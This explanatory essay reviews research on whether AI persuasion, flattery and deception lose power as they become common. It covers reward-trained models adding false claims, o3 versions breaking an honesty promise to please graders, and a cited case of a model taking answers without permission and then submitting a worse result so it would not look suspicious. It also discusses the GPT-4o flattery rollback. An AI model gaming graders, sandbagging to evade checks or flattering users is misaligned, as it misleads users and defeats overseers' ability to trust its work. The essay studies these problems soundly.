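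In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the audience, which consisted of 20 people with different personalities. Each person chose between two versions of a message, and the researchers trained the writing model on the version that the majority preferred. In one method, the writing model also learned to predict what the audience members thought about each version.

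After training with that method, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained Llama about 56 percent of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. One pitch from a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Qwen's posts won about 57.5 percent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

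The increases are easy to overstate. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation almost tripled but stayed below 5 percent. The share of Llama's posts containing it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, even though the posts became more popular. Still, the models' behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight.

The simulated shoppers in the experiment are still a good example of evaluators that can't learn from being misled. They chose a pitch but never received the product, so they never found out what the case was really made of. When real people compared Llama's pitches, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). This suggests that the gains carry over to a first encounter with real buyers, but the comparisons did not test a second encounter.

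El and Zou also compared each trained model with the untrained version of the same model, so the new style always competed with an older one. If two sellers used the same trained model, each would again win half the time. Their advantage would disappear even if shoppers never became more sceptical, but the additional false claims would remain.

### Models that learn what the evaluator wants

The systems in these experiments learned particular ways of winning approval. A more capable model might learn to infer what its evaluator rewards and produce that, in which case changing the evaluator would only change what the model produces. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found signs of this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

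The researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to measure because a model that pursues a high score and one that pursues good work behave alike whenever the grader rewards good work. The researchers therefore trained two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Any difference in the copies' behaviour would then probably come from their beliefs about the grader.

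In one test, a model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on programming style, although the trend varied from test to test.

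These versions had not been through safety training, and they come from a single training run of a model that is no longer among the strongest. The result still casts doubt on replacing an exploited evaluator as a fix. A model that tries to satisfy the grader will abandon an exploit as soon as it learns that the exploit no longer scores well, and will look for something else that does. If the new grader has no weaknesses, the model will behave well, but it will do so to satisfy the grader and may stop where nobody is grading it.

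Such a model might also anticipate an evaluator's suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This resembles a sender saving a lie for when it matters. Training against a fixed evaluator did not teach the model how suspicion grows, so it presumably got the idea from human writing about cheating or from reasoning about its situation.

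### Retraining the evaluator

When a language model exploits its reward model, developers often collect new choices between answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds. In each round, a small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, a much larger "gold" reward model chose between the answers in place of human raters, and a small reward model learned from those choices. The language model then trained against the small reward model. The researchers compared the two reward models' scores to measure how far the language model was scoring well on the small one but not on the large one.

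The gap between the two scores shrank with each round. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth. Retraining worked best when the researchers kept the choices from all earlier rounds and restarted the language model from its original state each time. If they continued training a model that had already learned to exploit the evaluator, the model often failed to recover, even with a better evaluator.

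This is good evidence that retraining fixes a reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer. The raters' preferences never changed, because the gold model was frozen. Anything the gold model wrongly scored highly in the first round would have scored just as highly in the fourth, and retraining would have made the small reward model reward it more reliably.

Keeping all the old choices might even be a mistake if the raters were changing. Suppose that in the two-tactic example, developers measured A's success rate at 80% in four rounds before release and at 20% in a fifth round after A had spread. If they pooled equal amounts of data from all five rounds, the average would be 68%, and the system would keep using A instead of B. Wolf and colleagues found that old data helps when the truth doesn't change, but if people adapt, that data reflects how they used to respond.

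Updating the evaluator more often creates other difficulties. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods of training a language model on a continuing stream of choices collapsed after a number of batches. Its method alternates between updating the reward model and the language model, and avoids the collapse with a small change to how the language model learns. A simulator made the choices in these experiments, so they can show that continual updating is stable, but not what happens as people get to know the model.

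### Tests that go after common deceptions

If an evaluator looked hardest for the most common deceptions, a deception should lose some of its advantage as it spreads, as the moths did when blue jays learned to spot them. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Each simulated AI model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how well it does on a safety test and another for how much good or harm it does in the world. A deceptive belief scores well on the test but causes harm. Models that score well leave more copies in the next generation.

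Deceptive beliefs became more common when the test never changed. In one set of runs, a deceptive group supplied 10 percent of the beliefs at the start, and 32 percent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive.

Eicher then changed the tests over time by adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs. With this change alone, the models did slightly but significantly less good in the world than under an unchanging test. Making the evaluator gradually better at telling helpful beliefs from harmful ones reduced deception, but also lowered the models' test scores. Only a combination of changing tests, a better evaluator and random changes in the models' beliefs made the models both less deceptive and more useful without lowering their scores. This combination reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 9 percentage points compared with the unchanging test.

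Eicher suggests that the changing tests may have disrupted the population until it adapted. The scoring formula may be another reason. A deceptive belief in this simulation is one that earns good marks, so asking more questions about it gives the models that hold it more chances to earn them. Each moth the blue jays found was food, but looking harder at a common deception helps only if the evaluator can recognise it as a deception.

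The simulation did not cover every combination of the three changes, so it can't show whether all of them were necessary. It also doesn't show how a deceptive belief's score varies with how common the belief is, which a direct test of the two-tactic example would need to show.

### What a direct measurement would need

None of these studies measures prevalence loss directly. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators but did not vary how often they met a tactic. El and Zou's audience had no memory, Wolf and colleagues' gold model stayed frozen, and in Eicher's study a belief's score did not change as the belief became more common. PARED's evaluator lowers the score of an overused feature, but the experiments did not test whether readers' reactions changed in the same way. *CharacterFlywheel* retrained its reward models on people's latest choices, so the models may have picked up some growing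 scepticism, but the study could not separate this from other changes in what people wanted.

An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning raters to groups that see the same tactic in, say, 5, 25 or 75 percent of answers. Only some raters in each group would learn afterwards which answers were false. The researchers would then train one reward model on each group's later choices and compare how highly the models scored the tactic. To separate prevalence from exposure, they would also have to vary the total number of answers, so that some raters saw the tactic the same number of times but among different numbers of honest answers. Singh and colleagues used part of this design when they trained people on inboxes with different shares of phishing emails, but they measured suspicion and did not train an AI system on the participants' judgments.

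## What happens when the system reaches millions of people

After release, the people an AI system encounters can grow tired of its tactics or stop believing them as they become common, whereas a fixed evaluator does not change. This loss of power changes how the developer trains the system only if somebody measures it and acts on it, and part of the harm falls on people who have nothing to do with the developer.

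### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's withdrawn April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a company discovering after release that its model flattered people. Before release, the new version generally did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared tasks such as mathematics, programming and conversation, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. Those users seemed to like it, based on measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how people used ChatGPT.

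Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI later wrote that it had released the model because of positive signals from users, and that "this was the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

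This might be a case of prevalence loss. One compliment is pleasant, but people who get one with every answer may realise that the compliments mean nothing. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, gives this reading some support. It says the company relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Alternatively, the flattery may have been excessive from the first message, and the tests missed it.

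The experts' unease before release favours the second explanation. The A/B test does too, because its participants presumably got the new version whenever they used ChatGPT and so saw flattery as often as everyone else did after release. If flattery became noticeable just because it was common, the test should have revealed it, unless the test was too short or its measures were too crude.

After release, many more people used the model, and they could discuss its answers with each other. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one person in a hundred couldn't stand the flattery, the average rating in a small test would hardly have changed, but among 500 million users, five million people would have had a reason to complain. Their complaints could also have shown other users what to look for. So the flattery was probably excessive from the start, and public discussion probably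 made it more obvious. OpenAI published no figures that could settle this. To do so, it would need to compare how the same people rated the model's first answers and its later ones, before they had read about the problem elsewhere.

In either case, the complaints affected the model because OpenAI's staff acted on them. The update had also added automatic feedback, a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes made the flattery worse by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding it in check.

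OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, take hands-on testing more seriously and let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to dislike flattery. But in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering AI felt more and more understood. A developer who rewarded that feeling over a longer period might end up with more flattery.

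### How Google measured learned blindness to advertisements

Google faced a similar slow-building problem years earlier. If it puts more ads on a search results page, people click on more of them at first, but over the following months they may learn to ignore ads, which is called ads blindness.

The immediate effect of a change is hard to separate from the effect of what people learn, because the immediate effect is usually much larger. It also varies with the season and with other updates to the site, and even a small variation can hide the learned effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they solved this at Google by showing both groups the same page again after the experiment.

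Suppose one group sees two advertisements per page for three months while another sees four, and then both see two. If the first group now clicks on 3 percent of advertisements and the second on 2.7 percent, the difference must come from what the second group learned during the three months, since both groups now see the same pages. These numbers are invented, but the real studies usually lasted about three months.

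The drawback is that the researchers have to wait until the end. To follow the learning as it happened, they added another group, made up of different people each day, who saw the new page for that day only. In the example, both this group and the long-term group see four advertisements today, but only the long-term group has been seeing four for weeks. Any difference between the groups shows how much people have learned so far.

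Hohnhold and colleagues used this method to follow ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements. In all ten, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level at roughly the same rate, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that this willingness could rise or fall depending on the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked before, including their relevance and the quality of the pages they led to.

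The team then built models that predicted the long-term effect from measurements available straight away, so Google did not need a three-month study for every decision. In 2011 the company changed the formula that ranks advertisements to account for how showing each advertisement would affect people's later behaviour. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that this was good for users and the business.

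This is strong evidence that a developer can measure a loss that builds slowly and include it in what a system optimises. Google had a good reason to do so because it controls all the advertisements on its results pages. It therefore bears much of the loss when people stop looking at them, as the sender with a large reach does in the two-tactic example.

A chatbot company could copy the design by giving one group a more flattering model for three months, then giving everyone the same model and comparing how readily the two groups accept its praise or follow its advice. But someone who clicks on a poor advertisement soon sees the poor page behind it, while someone who believes undeserved praise may never learn that it was undeserved. The experiment would also miss some of what people learn from one another. If users of the flattering model warned the comparison group, both groups would become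 more sceptical and the difference between them would shrink.

People may stop looking at advertisements without deciding that they are misleading, so ad blindness is not quite the same as disbelief. Adding more advertisements to a page also increases both their prevalence and people's exposure to them.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

Scientific papers offer a longer record of what happens when an AI habit spreads. Early versions of ChatGPT often used words such as "delve" and "intricate", which spread into the papers that scientists used it to write or polish. These words show how quickly an easily recognised habit can come and go, though using them isn't deceptive.

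Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 words and phrases. The table gives the share of articles that contained three of them:

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
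| underscores | 0.8% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |

Thirty of the 80 words became less common in 2025. Abstracts show the same rise up to 2024. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that the share of mathematics publications in the Scopus database using some form of "delve" grew from 0.02 percent in 2022 to 0.72 percent in 2024. To distinguish such jumps from ordinary changes in language, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* used each word's trend from 2021 to 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024, and found that some words were far more common than predicted.

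The most recent figures come from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that "delve" and its variants appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. The 2024 peak was almost as high in papers that never mentioned language models, so the rise did not come only from authors quoting chatbots. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23.

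Most of the affected words, like "underscore", have remained more common than before. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, checked 14,484 common words in 2.5 million papers published up to 2025 and found that 796 had become significantly more common since 2022, while only 71 had risen and then dropped. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found that the frequency of a set of typical AI words in engineering abstracts peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025. By December it had fallen to 51.5, still far above the 27 that the earlier trend predicted for that year.

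At least two things could have made "delve" decline. Writers may have started to remove it, or newer models may have stopped producing it.

Geng and Trotta (2025) argue in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that writers caused the decline of "delve" and similar words in abstracts on the preprint site arXiv. The decline began in April 2024, just after researchers had drawn attention to these words in March and April. Other researchers had attributed it to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model only in May, and it would have taken longer to affect published abstracts. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. That word is so common that it would hardly make a reader suspicious, and fewer people had read that it was typical of ChatGPT.

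The timing is good evidence about how the decline began, but changes in the models probably explain more of what followed. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models no longer use "delve" or "intricate". *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) compared the words in published abstracts with the words AI models produced. The Korean words that became less common in 2026, including those for "contribute" and "emphasize", were the ones a 2024 OpenAI model used most. The words still becoming more common were typical of 2026 models.

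That comparison used only five models and two styles of prompt. The receding words had also risen furthest above their trend in 2024, so some would probably have fallen back anyway. Still, the study of CHI papers reaches the same conclusion for English. It argues that writers trying to hide their use of AI would have cut more of the known words, and "underscore" was on the published lists too.

Nobody outside the companies knows why the newer models stopped using "delve". Developers may have heard the jokes about it and trained the habit out, in which case readers' reactions affected training. Or the word may have disappeared as a side effect of new training data.

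### A phrase that annoys readers when it adds up

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied how often papers use the phrase "rather than" and how readers feel about it. They noticed that recent AI models fill papers with statements of what the work does not do. In papers on language processing, the phrase rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026.

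Two of the researchers read 1,000 examples without knowing which papers they came from, and marked those that annoyed them. One marked 1.6 percent of the 2019 examples and 11.5 percent of the 2026 ones. The other marked none from 2019 and 8.3 percent from 2026.

Those rates add up over a paper. If each use has an 11.5 percent chance of annoying a reader, a paper with six uses, the median in 2026, has about a 52 percent chance (1 − 0.885⁶) of annoying that reader at least once. The researchers estimate that about 1 percent of 2019 papers would have annoyed the same reader.

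Zamaraeva and colleagues also found that the raters behind public training data, and reward models that anyone can download, tend to favour the phrase, and they suggest that this is why AI models overuse it. A rater comparing two answers may think "a hypothesis rather than a proven mechanism" sounds careful and honest, and reward it each time without having to read eight such phrases in the same paper.

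If they are right, the phrase loses power as it becomes common, and training on pairs of answers can't detect that loss. But the evidence for this explanation is mixed. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a small open model, at three stages of its training, and it used the phrase no more often after training on preferences than before. They think the habit comes from commercial developers' data or methods, which outsiders can't inspect.

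Both readers disliked more of the recent examples even though they judged each one with only a sentence on either side, so repetition isn't the whole problem either. The recent examples more often disparaged the rejected option, sometimes one that few people would have defended. Both readers already disliked the phrase and expected the 2026 papers to annoy them more, though they couldn't see which papers were from 2026. One reader seemed to become more sensitive as the work went on, and was annoyed by 17.9 percent of the 2026 examples in a later set. The other's rate fell to 5 percent.

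### What honest senders lose

Some scientists used "delve" long before ChatGPT. Thelwall and Kousha calculate that if AI caused the entire increase since 2021, it accounts for about 78 percent of the 2025 articles that contain the word. A reader who took "delve" as proof of AI writing would therefore be wrong about more than one in five of those articles, compared with one in ten in 2024 by the same calculation. As a habit becomes rarer in AI writing, a growing share of the people who still have it wrote without AI, and readers may go on suspecting them for years.

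Honest senders lose more when people become suspicious of messages in general. In the earlier signal detection example, raising the share of deceptive messages from 1 percent to 20 percent makes an honest sender about 90 times as likely to be wrongly suspected, even though the sender's behavior hasn't changed.

Publicity about a tactic may have this effect even before the tactic is common. In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues tested 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a news story in which Vladimir Putin was convicted of war crimes. Others watched a video about using the same tools to make art, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four real and four AI-generated fakes, had really happened.

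People who watched the video about fake news had 16 percent higher odds of calling an item fake than people who saw no video. If people would otherwise call half the items fake, they would call about 54 percent fake after watching it. The increase did not differ reliably between true and false items, and people became no better at telling them apart. Many said the video had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

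This result is less certain than it looks because the analysis treated each person's eight ratings as independent, which can make a chance difference appear significant. When the researchers calculated one score for each person's tendency to say "fake", the three groups did not differ reliably. People in all three groups could barely tell real news from fake news, perhaps because the researchers had avoided items that were too obvious. A video that taught people what to look for might have helped more.

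Even so, the pattern matches the phishing-training experiments, where suspicion also spread to genuine emails. A small increase in suspicion can do a lot of harm because honest messages usually far outnumber deceptive ones. If 95 of 100 news stories are true, doubting an extra 4 percent of stories, true and false alike, means doubting about 19 true ones for every false one.

An AI developer bears little of this harm itself. If one company's chatbot makes people distrust praise from every chatbot, a competitor whose model praises only good work loses credibility too. The Google experiments would not have detected such a loss, because they measured what people did on Google's own pages.

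### Replacing a tactic before people learn it

Timing also affects whether a developer notices prevalence loss. If people take a year to see through a tactic and the developer replaces it after ten weeks, most of the loss never happens.

Take tactic A from the two-tactic example, which succeeds 80 percent of the time when it is new and 20 percent when people have fully adapted to seeing it in every message. Suppose a system uses it constantly, and its success rate covers half of the remaining distance to 20 percent every *h* weeks. If the developer replaces it after *T* weeks, its average success in percent over that time is

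20 + 60 × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)) / ((*T*/*h*) ln 2).

| Time for half the loss to occur | Average success if replaced after 10 weeks | Average success if replaced after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 29% | 22% |
| 4 weeks | 49% | 27% |
| 10 weeks | 63% | 36% |
| 26 weeks | 73% | 52% |
| 52 weeks | 76% | 63% |

The honest tactic, B, has a constant success rate of 50 percent. If a new tactic appears every ten weeks, the sender does better with A than with B unless people learn half of what they will ever learn within about four weeks. If a new tactic appears only once a year, B is still nearly as good as A even when people take almost six months to learn that much.

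Ten weeks between updates is realistic. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model a year earlier, or about one every ten weeks. An update doesn't necessarily replace a tactic. The CHI papers suggest that particular words can come and go within about two years, while the underlying habit of polishing text with AI continues.

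How fast people learn varies widely. Quiz takers became harder to mislead within ten questions, and ChatGPT's users objected to its flattery within days. Yet over three weeks Ibrahim and colleagues saw little sign that people discounted flattery, and Google used studies of about three months to measure how people adapted to advertisements. Nobody seems to have published both speeds for the same AI tactic, so it is unclear which row of the table is most realistic.

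An effect can fade without people having learned anything. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment, with about 300,000 users in each group, in which a change to a Microsoft application reduced page views in the first week but had no detectable effect by the end of the third. People saw the change only when they first opened the updated application, so the effect may have faded because fewer people were seeing it.

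Frequent updates also make the loss harder to measure. A three-month study like Google's would still be running when the next version came out. A developer would have to keep one group of users on an old model, or predict the long-term loss from early signs, as Google learned to do.

Replacing a tactic also helps the sender less if people's suspicion carries over to the new one. If half of the suspicion carries over, a replacement for a fully worn-out tactic starts at 50 percent instead of 80.

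A tactic that needs to work only once can succeed even if it would lose power with repeated use. A scammer who empties a person's savings account doesn't need that person's trust next month, and a campaign that misleads voters just before an election gets what it wanted before they find out. Later victims may be harder to fool if earlier ones warn them, but a system that talks to millions of people can use a new trick on all of them in the same afternoon, before anyone has time to learn from someone else's mistake. An automated filter might still stop some of those messages.

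If a deceptive trick keeps working however common it becomes, training that accounts for tactics losing power as they spread would not discourage it. The developer would have to penalise the deception itself.
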